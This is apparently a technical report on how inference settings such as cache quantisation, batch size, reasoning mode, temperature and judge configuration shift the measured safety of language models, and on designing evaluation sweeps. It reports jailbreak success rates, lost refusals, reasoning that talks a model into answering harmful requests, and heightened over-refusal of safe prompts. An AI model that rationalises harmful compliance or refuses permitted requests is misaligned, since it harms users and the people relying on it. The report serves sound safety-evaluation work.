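With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose only 3%, so someone monitoring perplexity would have noticed almost nothing. Other models broke down at very different precisions. Qwen2.5-7B began to fail at six bits and lost 90.3% of its refusals at four. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% at four bits, 1.7% at three and 58.1% at two. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at three bits and 91.8% at two.

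Mistral is the best evidence for silent failure. Qwen's collapse was obvious, since its perplexity at six bits was about 1,800 times the original and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. At very low precision, models may also lose the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, but its refusal rate for safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

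#### Why perplexity can miss the damage

Perplexity averages over everything the model predicts, whereas refusal seems to depend on a small part of the activations. Rounding can damage that part, depending on how the software sets the rounding scale. Suppose one channel (one position in the key vector) varies over a range of 30, and a channel that matters for refusal varies over a range of 2. A single 4-bit scale for all channels has 15 steps of size 2, so the second channel spans only one step and loses nearly all its detail. If that channel had its own scale, its steps would be about 0.13.

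Xu and colleagues used this reasoning to choose repairs. One repair keeps the cache for the first two layers at 16 bits, and another gives each group of 64 channels its own scale. The next table gives the share of refusals lost after each of these two repairs.

| Model and cache precision | No repair | First two layers at 16 bits | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
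| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

The repair that worked for Qwen did little for Gemma, and vice versa, so "a 4-bit cache" is an incomplete description of an operating point. Llama's differences rest on only a handful of responses. Results can also vary between 8-bit formats. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point format and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% under simulated evenly spaced 8-bit rounding. Floating-point formats use some of their bits to cover a wide range, which leaves fewer for detail.

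### Why the studies disagree

Quantization format cannot fully explain the gap between Prasad and Pal's results and the audit, because both tested 4-bit AWQ. Seven of nine models were unharmed in Prasad and Pal's study, while Kadadekar's protocol rejected four of five AWQ versions in the audit. Format does explain much of the variation within the audit, where 4-bit GGUF did far less damage than AWQ or GPTQ.

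The choice of baseline precision probably explains very little of the losses in judged refusal. Kadadekar compares each quantised version with the FP16 model or, if there isn't one, with the most precise version available. Judging by the row counts, two of the six models had Q8_0 as their baseline. In the other four, Q8_0 changed judged refusal by at most 2.6 points, far less than most of the losses.

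A more worrying possibility is that a difference in the prompt template or serving software changed both quality and refusal. The audit added the AWQ and GPTQ versions to earlier GGUF tests, and both 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B scored about 8 points higher than the baseline on a quality measure. Rounding does not normally improve a model by that much. Rerunning the FP16 model in exactly the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ versions would settle this.

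The models themselves are a more likely cause. In the audit, Llama 3.2 1B lost over 60 points with AWQ and GPTQ, and the 3B version lost just over 20. Prasad and Pal found clear damage in the model that was weakest to begin with. SmolLM3-3B's rise of 17.5 points is about as large as the audit's losses for Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. Small or weakly trained models may have more prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying, so that the same amount of rounding flips more refusals.

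The studies also measure different outcomes. Prasad and Pal report harmful output, while the audit reports lost refusals. A model that stops refusing may write something harmless or useless. Xu and colleagues also count changes in one direction only. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, and rounding turns nine refusals into compliance and nine cases of compliance into refusals. Attack success stays at 40%, but the model has lost 15% of its original refusals. Mistral's 15.2% could therefore correspond to a smaller rise in attack success, or none.

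Differences between models and measures can explain much of the disagreement, but the size of the audit's largest losses remains uncertain until someone repeats the measurements with a matched baseline. Xu and colleagues' result concerns the cache, which a deployer sets separately from the weights, so it does not contradict Prasad and Pal's.

### Batch size

Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded, even under greedy decoding. In principle, a user could receive a harmful answer because of how busy the server was. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested this and found a real but very small effect.

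In the initial test of three models with one to three billion parameters, changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of results on ordinary ability tests, according to automatic scoring. One reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real; most of the others were refusals in different words. This lowered the rate for safety results to about 0.16%. The reviewer checked only changes that the software had flagged, so the corrected rate could leave out some real ones, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to match the losses from quantisation.

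In an extension to 15 models, safety results did not generally change more than ability results. Safety results changed at rates from zero to 2.39%, and changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. Many of these changes may also be false alarms, because the extension used automatic phrase matching. Models whose text changed more with batch size also had more safety changes (a correlation of 0.91). A deployer could therefore check for changed text first, since this doesn't require a judge.

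Kadadekar also confirmed on one set-up that the labels changed because the arithmetic varies with batch size. Standard vLLM changed the label on 22 of the 55 prompts that had looked sensitive to batching, while a version that keeps its arithmetic the same at every batch size changed none.

Another experiment tested whether the other requests in a batch affect a model's response. It found no overall effect, but it could not have detected one smaller than 4.7 points. The software log confirmed that requests ran together in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 changes between refusal and compliance, 28 were in the unsafe direction, so the experiment is worth repeating with more data.

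Larsen's flip rates under greedy decoding, 5% to 12%, are much higher than 0.16%, partly because they cover only harmful prompts and include judge noise and shifts between refusal and partial compliance.

### Reasoning on or off

Deployers can turn reasoning on or off in some models and choose among several levels of effort in others. Turning reasoning on changes far more of the computation than rounding differences do, because the answer then depends on the whole chain of thought.

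In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three Qwen3 models in both modes. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed on one set of jailbreak prompts, the reasoning identified the request as harmful but then justified answering it. More than half of these justifications treated a warning as sufficient, and most of the rest reinterpreted the request as innocent, for example as a student's question.

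This setting can also change the largest safety gain an intervention could achieve. Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on corrected reasoning, which cut its average rate of harmful answers with reasoning on from 39.8% to 6.1%, a gain of 33.7 points. With reasoning off, the untrained model's rate was 30.9%, so no intervention could lower it by more than 30.9 points. The reasoning-on and reasoning-off results come from separate experiments, which gave slightly different rates for the untrained model with reasoning on (39.8% and 41.5%), so the comparison is approximate.

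*The Cost of Thinking* (2025) likewise found that attacks succeeded more often with reasoning on in almost every comparison, for both open and closed models. But attacks can also succeed less often with reasoning on. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned harmful requests into multiple-choice questions with only harmful options. When the questions were in Chinese, the highest attack success rate for Qwen3-8B across their prompt formats was 86.7% with reasoning on and 96.0% with it off. In English the rates were 99.7% and 98.3%, which are too close to distinguish and so near 100% that reasoning had little room to increase attack success.

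Reasoning can also help if training has taught the model to use it for safety. OpenAI says its models better resist attempts to bypass its rules because they were trained to reason. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots performance over several levels of reasoning effort, on the grounds that a curve gives a fuller picture than a single score. But its main tables on disallowed content give one score per model in each category, so a customer who lowers the effort to save money can't tell from them whether the model will produce more disallowed content.

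## How to design a sweep

A *sweep* repeats a test over a planned set of operating points. Most safety tests use only one, usually with greedy decoding, and researchers disagree about whether that is good enough.

### Greedy decoding or sampling

*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing style affects safety, using 18 models and 879 prompts in English and Bengali. It used greedy decoding, with a temperature of 0 and a top-p of 1. The paper argues that a temperature of 0 isolates the model's decision from sampling noise, and cites evidence that decoding settings alone can move an open model's safety rate from near zero to over 95% on the same prompts. Requests in formal newspaper Bengali obtained partly or fully harmful answers 63.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% for casual Bengali. Greedy decoding suits this kind of comparison because both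 sides use the same setting and each prompt needs only one response.

Evidence that inference settings can greatly change a safety rate is a reason not to rely on one setting. A result from greedy decoding may be a poor guide to what happens when a deployer uses sampling. Beyer and colleagues make this objection, pointing out that repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 can break even frontier models without any change to the prompt. Greedy decoding can also overstate how well an attack works, since a prompt that succeeds under it may succeed only some of the time with sampling.

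In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful commands in other grammatical forms, such as conditional sentences. On Gemma-2 2B, the most effective form raised attack success by 24 points under greedy decoding, but it raised the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in ten samples by 60 points.

Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily make a result more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. To adapt one of Miller's examples to refusals, suppose that a model's chance of refusing varies evenly across prompts from one-third to 1. With sampling, it gives harmful answers 33% of the time on average. Greedy decoding turns every chance above one-half into a certain refusal, so the measured harm rate drops to 25%.

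In another of Miller's examples, the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. A greedy test then has the same average and total variance as a test with one sample per prompt, but drawing more samples per prompt reduces the variance. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 2.5 points under greedy decoding and 1.7 points with five samples per prompt.

Greedy decoding also doesn't guarantee reproducible responses. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Claude models at a temperature of 0. Repeated responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

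Greedy decoding is a good choice for comparing prompts, checking that test software works and finding a model's most likely decision. Estimating how much harm users will encounter requires the deployer's settings. A temperature sweep can serve both purposes because its lowest point is greedy decoding.

### Choosing settings and ranges

The evaluator starts by listing every setting the deployer can change. The list is shorter for an API customer than for someone hosting open weights, and some APIs that Chen and colleagues tested did not offer a temperature setting.

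*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives evaluators a useful checklist of what to record: the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the company serving the model, any known quantisation and whether safeguards are on. The document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. It mainly covers capability tests and leaves out refusal testing, but safety tests need the same records.

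Evaluators should log the values that the server used, because software fills in any setting that a request omits. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, had a baseline temperature of 0.6 for three self-hosted Qwen models. When an agent's software omitted the temperature, the server used 0.6 for Qwen3.5-27B but 1.0 for Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Anyone comparing these models without setting the temperature could mistake an effect of temperature for a difference between the models.

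A similar problem arises when evaluators choose decoding settings by different rules for different models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used the recommended sampling settings for open models and greedy decoding for closed models that had no recommendation. Each model kept its settings across the test conditions, so comparisons within a model are fair, but differences between open and closed models could partly reflect the decoding settings.

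Documented limits and recommended defaults are a sensible basis for each setting's range. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ran each open model at its published defaults, including temperatures of 0.6 for one Qwen model and 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. A temperature sweep that stopped at 1 would leave out Seed-OSS's default. The sweep should include the default, the value the developer originally tested, and both ends of the range. If the software has no upper limit, the evaluator can raise the setting until the text becomes incoherent.

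### Cells, controls and cost

A grid tests every combination of the chosen values, and each combination is a cell. Suppose a developer tests a steering vector at four temperatures, three strengths and two precisions. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells. With 400 harmful prompts and five samples per prompt, the grid requires 24 × 400 × 5 = 48,000 responses.

The matched control has no steering strength, so it needs only one cell for each combination of temperature and precision. Those eight cells add 16,000 responses, bringing the total to 64,000. Larsen collected slightly more than that in a single-author study.

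Each cell also needs measurements of over-refusal, ability and coherence. Measuring over-refusal takes little compute, since harmless prompts don't need an attack. Running 200 of them once in each of the 32 cells takes 6,400 responses. The evaluator can check coherence on the responses already collected. Ability tests should use the same settings as the harm tests, because *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most benchmarks. If a developer measured harm at a temperature of 1 but ability under greedy decoding, the results could overstate the model's ability at the settings used for the harm tests.

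Attacks that adapt to the model's responses take much more compute. PAIR, for example, can use up to 60 responses per prompt, so running it on 400 prompts in all 32 cells could require 768,000 responses. Finding the attack prompts at one setting and reusing them everywhere takes less compute, but it misses attacks that work only at other settings. A reasonable compromise is to reuse the prompts across the grid and run the full attack in a few cells, including the default and the worst.

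#### More prompts or more samples

Miller's analysis shows how to divide a fixed number of responses between prompts and samples. The variance of the average harm rate is

(V + S/K) / n,

where n is the number of prompts and K the number of samples per prompt. V is the variance between the prompts' true harm rates, and S is the average variance of a single response around its prompt's rate. Extra samples shrink only S/K, while extra prompts shrink everything. When harm rates vary evenly from 0 to 1, testing 400 prompts five times gives 2.3 times the variance of testing 2,000 prompts once.

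But evaluators often can't get 2,000 good prompts. According to Beyer and colleagues, the commonly used sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500. Repeated sampling also shows how often at least one of five responses to a prompt is harmful, which one response per prompt can't show. Ruling out rare leaks takes far more samples, as the confidence bounds for unlearning showed.

Responses to the same prompt are not independent. If 400 prompts get five responses each, the harm rate is 10%, and all five responses to a prompt always agree, the standard error is 1.5 points. Treating the 2,000 responses as independent would understate it as 0.7 points. Miller recommends averaging the responses to each prompt and then calculating the standard error across prompts.

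Using the same prompts in every cell makes comparisons more precise. Suppose harm rates are 10% in one cell and 14% in another, with one response to each of 400 prompts. If the cells used different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 2.3 points. With the same prompts and a correlation of 0.8 between the results, it would be 1.0 point. The smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time would fall from about six points to three. The same method works for the safety gain, by subtracting the treated model's result from the control's on each prompt.

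### The judge's settings

The judge that labels the responses should use the same model, prompt and temperature in every cell, including the control cells. Otherwise, a change in the judge could look like a change in harm.

Evaluators can leave the judge's temperature unset without noticing. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its judge without specifying a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline items switched between pass and fail, with disagreement of up to about 50% on a single item.

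Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the problem but did not remove it. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline items still gave inconsistent results, even when the judge could choose only the most probable token. Tamba also notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, so this remedy is unavailable for them.

These figures are for borderline items, so they would overstate the noise in a typical test. Larsen's judge, which also ran at the default of 1.0, rarely judged identical responses differently. But a setting that produces more borderline responses would also increase judge noise, so noise can differ between cells.

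The usual choices of temperature have little justification. *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers most often fix the judge's temperature at 0.1 or 1.0. A higher temperature adds noise, but averaging repeated scores can remove much of it. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread between repeated scores rose from 0.07 at a temperature of 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures.

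A judge at temperature 0 is more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If it gives "harmful" only a slightly higher probability, it will usually return that verdict every time, which hides its uncertainty. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some safety judges changed their votes even at temperature 0 when they had almost no preference between two responses. It recommends averaging repeated judgements. To save money, an evaluator can repeat a sample of the judgements in each cell and add more repeats only where the verdicts differ.

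#### How the judge changes attack success

Monteuuis and colleagues measured how several choices change the reported attack success rate. They tested four attacks on five models, using two sizes of Llama Guard as the judge. An attack counted as successful only if the judge classified the response as harmful a set number of times in a row.

| Choice | Change | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|---|
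| Harmful verdicts required when scoring | From 1 to 10 | Falls by 12 to 24 points |
| Harmful verdicts required when building the attack | From 1 to 10 | Rises by 12 to 30 points |
| Judge's temperature when scoring | From 0 to 1 | Falls by 15 to 54 points |
| Tested model's temperature when scoring | From 0 to 1 | Changes by up to 18 points, in either direction |

In the paper's results, a higher judge temperature lowered attack success, the opposite of the effect described in its introduction. The largest change was in Crescendo, whose success rate fell from 86% to 32% when the attack needed ten harmful verdicts. Judge noise explains such a fall, because a judge that calls a response harmful 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row. At a judge temperature of 0, requiring ten verdicts instead of one made no difference. With the usual rule of one verdict, judge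 noise could move the rate in either direction.

A stricter rule for selecting attack prompts raises the measured success rate because it keeps only prompts that work consistently. Two studies of the same attack can therefore report different success rates if their selection rules differ.

Monteuuis and colleagues' data are too weak to support their conclusion that researchers need not report the tested model's temperature. The paper gives the number of prompts as both 10 and 1,000. Ten is more plausible, because the prompts came from JailbreakBench, which contains only 100 harmful ones. With so few prompts, a change of 18 points could be mostly noise, and a real effect of several points could go unnoticed.

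#### Checking the judge

The choice of judge can matter as much as its settings. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million responses. The two judges' attack success rates differed by as much as 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. The researchers recommend using more than one judge and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.

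Checking 50 of the judge's labels in each of four cells (the default, the most extreme setting and the control for each) would be more useful than spreading 100 checks over 32 cells. About three checks per cell would be too few to detect a judge that fails at high temperatures, but 50 would probably reveal one that is right 90% of the time in one cell and 60% in another. The evaluator can also relabel all the saved responses with a second judge, without running the tested model again.

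Human labels are also imperfect. Two native speakers who labelled responses for Islam and colleagues agreed with each other slightly less than the judge agreed with the main annotator. Chen and colleagues ran the judge with three wordings of its instructions, accepted a label when all three runs agreed, and decided the remaining cases themselves. This focuses human effort on the difficult cases, but it can't catch errors that the judge makes under all three wordings.

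### Fixing the analysis in advance

A large grid gives an evaluator many results to choose from, and the definition of harm alone can change the conclusion. In Islam and colleagues' tests, 53.6% of responses were at least partly harmful, but only 14.7% were strictly harmful. An evaluator who chose the definition after seeing these results could make the same models look much safer or more dangerous.

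Before the sweep, the evaluator should therefore write down:

- what counts as harmful, and how to treat partial, garbled or unfinished answers
- which judge to use, with its prompt and settings
- the main results to report, such as the highest harm rate and the smallest safety gain in any cell
- how much over-refusal or loss of ability makes a cell unusable
- how to correct for the number of cells

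The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends deciding on the experiments and drafting the report before testing begins, which it calls preregistration.

If the evaluator will also use the sweep to choose a steering strength, the final test needs separate prompts, as in Raj's procedure of choosing a setting, freezing it and then confirming it. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of a test set for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation, though it says the absolute size of each set matters more. With 400 prompts, that split leaves only about 100 for the final test, so a harm rate of 10% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. An even split would reduce the error to 2.1 points.

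The evaluator should run a small trial before the full sweep. Trying a few prompts at the most extreme settings can show whether the server ignores a setting or cuts responses short. The evaluator can also compare the results at the default settings with published results, since a large difference may mean that the server is running a degraded version of the model.

### Searching between the grid points

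The first grid shows roughly where the harm rate changes, and the evaluator can then add points there. For example, a grid of temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1 would show PreSafe's sharp rise in attack success above 0.8, but not where between 0.5 and 1 the rise began.

One way to find the start of such a rise is to test the middle of the interval, keep the half that contains the rise and repeat. Four extra points would narrow an interval of 0.5 to about 0.03. This works only if the curve has a single rise and the difference between neighbouring points is larger than the noise.

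Some curves have a peak instead. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how often four models solved problems in coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. When a model answered a question correctly under greedy decoding, its success rate on that question usually fell as the temperature rose. On most of the other questions, the success rate rose from zero to a single peak and then fell, and the temperature of the peak differed from question to question.

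If a model refuses a prompt under greedy decoding, harmful answers may be most likely at an intermediate temperature, although Orly and colleagues did not test this. A sweep that tested only the lowest and highest temperatures could miss those answers completely, because the model would refuse at one and produce nonsense at the other. Orly and colleagues also found that the range of temperatures that worked well narrowed slowly as questions got harder. If the same is true of rare harmful answers, finding them may require testing more closely spaced temperatures.

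Orly and colleagues also found that the best single temperature depends on the number of attempts. The worst temperature for safety could depend on it too. In the two-option example, average compliance fell slightly between greedy decoding and a temperature of 1, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in five rose from 10.0% to 17.8%. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that greedy decoding was more dangerous. With five saved responses per prompt, the evaluator can calculate both measures without generating more responses.

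### Cheaper designs

The next table compares the full grid with four alternatives, using 400 harmful prompts and five samples except where stated.

| Design | Treated cells | Control cells | Responses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 24 | 8 | 64,000 | Misses changes between the chosen values |
| Two values of each setting | 8 | 4 | 24,000 | Misses peaks in the middle |
| One setting at a time | 7 | 5 | 24,000 | Misses interactions |
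| Random combinations | 24 | 24 | 96,000 | Misses small bad regions |
| Two stages | 24, then 6 | 8, then up to 6 | Up to 36,800 | Misses rare failures |

A coarse grid is reasonable when earlier tests suggest that harm changes smoothly in one direction. Changing one setting at a time from the default takes as little compute, but it can't detect interactions, such as one between precision and temperature.

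Random search draws each combination of settings at random from the allowed ranges. It tests 24 different temperatures instead of four, which helps when only one or two settings matter and nobody knows which. The 24 random draws will miss a bad region 8% of the time if it covers 10% of the possible combinations, and 62% of the time if it covers 2%.

Random search can also require more controls than the grid. The grid reuses each control for three steering strengths, whereas 24 random combinations generally need 24 controls. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing eight random combinations of the generation settings and testing all three strengths at each. The evaluator also needs to add the default and the ends of the range by hand, because random draws will probably miss them.

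In a staged design, the evaluator first screens every cell with one response per prompt, which takes 12,800 responses for the 32 cells. The evaluator then runs the six worst cells and their controls with five fresh samples per prompt, adding at most 24,000 responses. The two stages together use over 40% fewer responses than the full grid. But a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in five will usually look safe in the first stage, so the screen can discard a cell with many such prompts. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can choose a few cells in advance, such as the default and the highest temperature, and include them in the second stage regardless of their first results.

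### Confirming the worst cell

The highest measured harm rate in a grid tends to be too high. Suppose that all 24 cells have a true harm rate of 10% and that each measurement has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The highest measured rate will average about 12.9% by chance alone. Using the same prompts in every cell reduces this bias because the cells then share some of their error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the highest rate will average about 11.3%.

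This bias makes an intervention look more fragile than it is, whereas picking the best steering strength from a sweep makes it look better.

The simplest remedy is to rerun the worst cell and its control, and report the new result. New responses to the same prompts remove the luck of sampling, but the cell may also have looked bad because of the particular prompts in the test. New prompts remove both kinds of luck, and they are essential under greedy decoding because the old prompts would mostly give the same responses.

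A rerun gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen cell, but another cell could still be worse. If two cells have true harm rates of 14% and 15%, with independent standard errors of 1.5 points, the 14% cell will have the higher measured rate about a third of the time. Rerunning the worst three cells is therefore sensible. With their controls, this adds at most 12,000 responses to the example.

If a rerun is too expensive, the evaluator can correct for the number of comparisons. A 95% upper confidence limit is too low 5% of the time, so among 24 independent limits there is a 71% chance that at least one is too low. The Bonferroni correction, which Larsen used when comparing temperatures, divides the 5% by the number of cells. In the example, the margin above each measured rate grows from 2.5 to 4.3 points. The evaluator can then be at least about 95% confident that all 24 limits hold, whether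 or not the errors are independent. If the errors are strongly correlated, the margin is wider than necessary.

Klerings and colleagues handled selection differently, by resampling their prompts 10,000 times and picking the worst grammatical form again each time. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty about which form is worst as well as how bad it is. The highest measured rate is still biased upwards, so this method does not fully replace a fresh test.

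The evaluator could also analyse all the cells together. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which it found often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. In a sweep, such a model could combine an effect for each prompt with effects for temperature, strength and precision. Without interactions, it would describe the 24 cells with seven numbers for the settings instead of 24 separate averages, so a cell that looked bad by chance would have less influence. But if a real interaction made a cell bad, the model would make that cell look better than it was. Before trusting the model, the evaluator should check whether its predictions match the worst measured cells.

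## What counts as robust when the deployer chooses

A sweep gives two harm rates at each operating point, H0 for the matched control and H1 for the model with the intervention. Developers often reduce these to a short statement, such as "the method cuts attack success by 40 points and is robust to temperature". Such a statement could mean several things, and an intervention can satisfy one meaning but not another.

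### Four kinds of claim

A *point claim* gives the safety gain at one stated operating point k₀:

G(k₀) = g.

An *average claim* gives the expected gain over a stated distribution of deployments. If w(k) is the share of use at operating point k, the claim is

Σ w(k) G(k) = g.

A *range claim* covers every operating point in a stated set K. It limits either the smallest gain or the largest remaining harm:

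min G(k) ≥ g, or max H1(k) ≤ h, over all k in K.

A *frontier claim* compares two interventions whose strength can vary. Let F(u) be the lowest harm rate that an intervention reaches while keeping usefulness at u or above. Intervention X has a better frontier than Y if

F_X(u) < F_Y(u) for every level of usefulness u that both can reach with the intervention switched on.

The last condition is necessary because both interventions do nothing at strength zero, so the two curves meet at the unmodified model.

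### Two interventions compared

Suppose a developer tests interventions A and B at temperatures of 0 and 1. The numbers are invented.

| | Control | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate at T = 0 | 20% | 2% | 8% |
| Harm rate at T = 1 | 30% | 18% | 10% |
| Gain at T = 0 | – | 18 points | 12 points |
| Gain at T = 1 | – | 12 points | 20 points |
| Smallest gain | – | 12 points | 12 points |
| Largest remaining harm | 30% | 18% | 10% |

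A does better on the point claim at T = 0, and B does better at T = 1. B also leaves less harm in the worst case. Their smallest gains are equal, but at the settings where those gains occur, A leaves a harm rate of 18% and B leaves 8%.

The claim about the average depends on how people use the model. If a share w of requests runs at T = 1, the average gain is 18 − 6w points for A and 12 + 8w for B. These are equal at w = 3/7, so A has the larger average gain if fewer than about 43% of requests run at T = 1.

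Another weakness of the smallest gain is that it can never exceed the control's lowest harm rate. If K included a temperature at which the control wrote gibberish and had a harm rate of 3%, no intervention could have a smallest gain above 3 percentage points. The largest remaining harm avoids this problem, but it can make an intervention look good because the model was already safe, so readers also need H0.

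Some measures fall between an average and a worst case. For use during development, Scholten and colleagues propose a score equal to average leakage plus twice its standard deviation. They apply it to responses at one operating point, but the same formula works across settings. With equal use of both temperatures, A's average harm rate is 10% with a standard deviation of 8 points, for a score of 26. B's average is 9% with a standard deviation of 1 point, for a score of 11. The averages are close, but A scores much higher because its harm rate depends more on temperature.

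A claim tested at one setting does not extend to a range of settings, however high its statistical confidence. Scholten and colleagues' upper bounds on leakage, for example, apply to the next response from the same model to the same prompt, sampled in the same way. A developer who took a million samples at T = 0 would still know nothing about the model's behavior at T = 1.

A claim about a range of settings also strictly covers only the settings tested. In the earlier top-p example, compliance jumped from zero to 10% at a single temperature, so linear interpolation between two tested values can miss a sudden change.

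### What API customers can change

Several API providers have withdrawn temperature and top-p from recent models, and customers now mostly control how much the model reasons.

OpenAI's customers must remove both settings from any GPT-6 request that uses reasoning, according to *Using GPT-6*. Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 accepts only the default values. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the server ignores custom values, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

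| Model | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not accepted | Always on, adjustable effort |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Accepted only with reasoning off | Off, or adjustable effort |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Default values only | On by default |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can return an error | On by default, adjustable effort |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Custom values ignored | Adjustable level |

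An ignored setting is more likely to mislead an evaluator than a rejected one. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature, so someone who swept it would get similar harm rates at every value and might conclude that the model was perfectly robust. The evaluator can catch this by checking whether responses become more varied as the requested temperature rises.

Providers also restrict combinations of settings. GPT-6.1 Terra has six levels of reasoning effort, including none. A full grid with four temperatures would have 24 cells, but customers can use only nine: four temperatures with reasoning off and five effort levels with it on. Anthropic lets customers turn off thinking on Claude Opus 5 only when effort is at "high" or below. K should contain the combinations customers can use.

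Default effort can change between versions. It is high for Claude Opus 5 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*. A customer who upgrades without setting the effort therefore changes both the model and the effort level. Testing both models at their defaults shows what such a customer will experience, but not whether the new model is safer at equal effort.

Customers can also change the effort level partway through a conversation on GPT-6, and on some Claude models through a beta feature. Five effort levels over four turns give 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences. An evaluator can't test them all, but could at least switch between the highest and lowest levels just before the harmful request. Testing each level only in separate conversations would miss any effect of the switch.

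#### Filters and classifiers

According to Google's *Safety settings*, customers can adjust the Gemini API's filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Each filter has four thresholds, from off to blocking anything with at least a low probability of being unsafe. The default is off for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on.

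Five filters with four thresholds each make 1,024 combinations, but an evaluator can support a range claim about the filters by testing only two, provided that both tests use the same responses. Each stricter threshold also blocks everything that the looser ones block, so the filters let through the most harm when all are off and block the largest amount of harmless content when all are at their strictest.

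A threshold name such as "Block medium and above" does not fully describe an operating point, because it can mean different things in different services. The Gemini API blocks content based on its probability of being unsafe, regardless of severity. The default method on Google Cloud is based on severity, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

OpenAI and Anthropic run classifiers too. According to *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's classifiers check outputs for cyber and biology misuse as the model writes, and sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that check both requests and responses. Customers can opt in to a fallback that sends refused requests to another model.

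A fallback model that answers the requests classifiers block can change the system's harm rate. Suppose the classifiers block 95 of 100 harmful requests and the main model gives harmful answers to the other five. If the fallback model gives harmful answers to 4% of the 95 blocked requests, the overall rate rises from 5% to 8.8%. A safety claim that covers only the main model would not include this increase.

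Blocked requests can also distort a test. The Gemini API returns an error when a filter blocks a request or response. Suppose the filters block 60 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of the other 40 get harmful answers. The attack success rate is 10%, but software that discards errors would report 25%. The error code distinguishes a safety block from other failures, so the evaluator should save it.

### What a host of open weights can change

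A deployer who runs downloaded weights can change all the settings in this report, including precision, cache format and sampling order, and developers can only recommend values. If the safety intervention is a separate adapter or steering vector, the deployer can also reduce its strength or leave it out.

A restriction in a developer's own API applies only to customers of that API. Moonshot AI's API, for example, fixes the temperature for kimi-k2.6, sets top-p at 0.95, and allows only one response per request. If a developer also publishes a model's weights, anyone who hosts them can use other settings.

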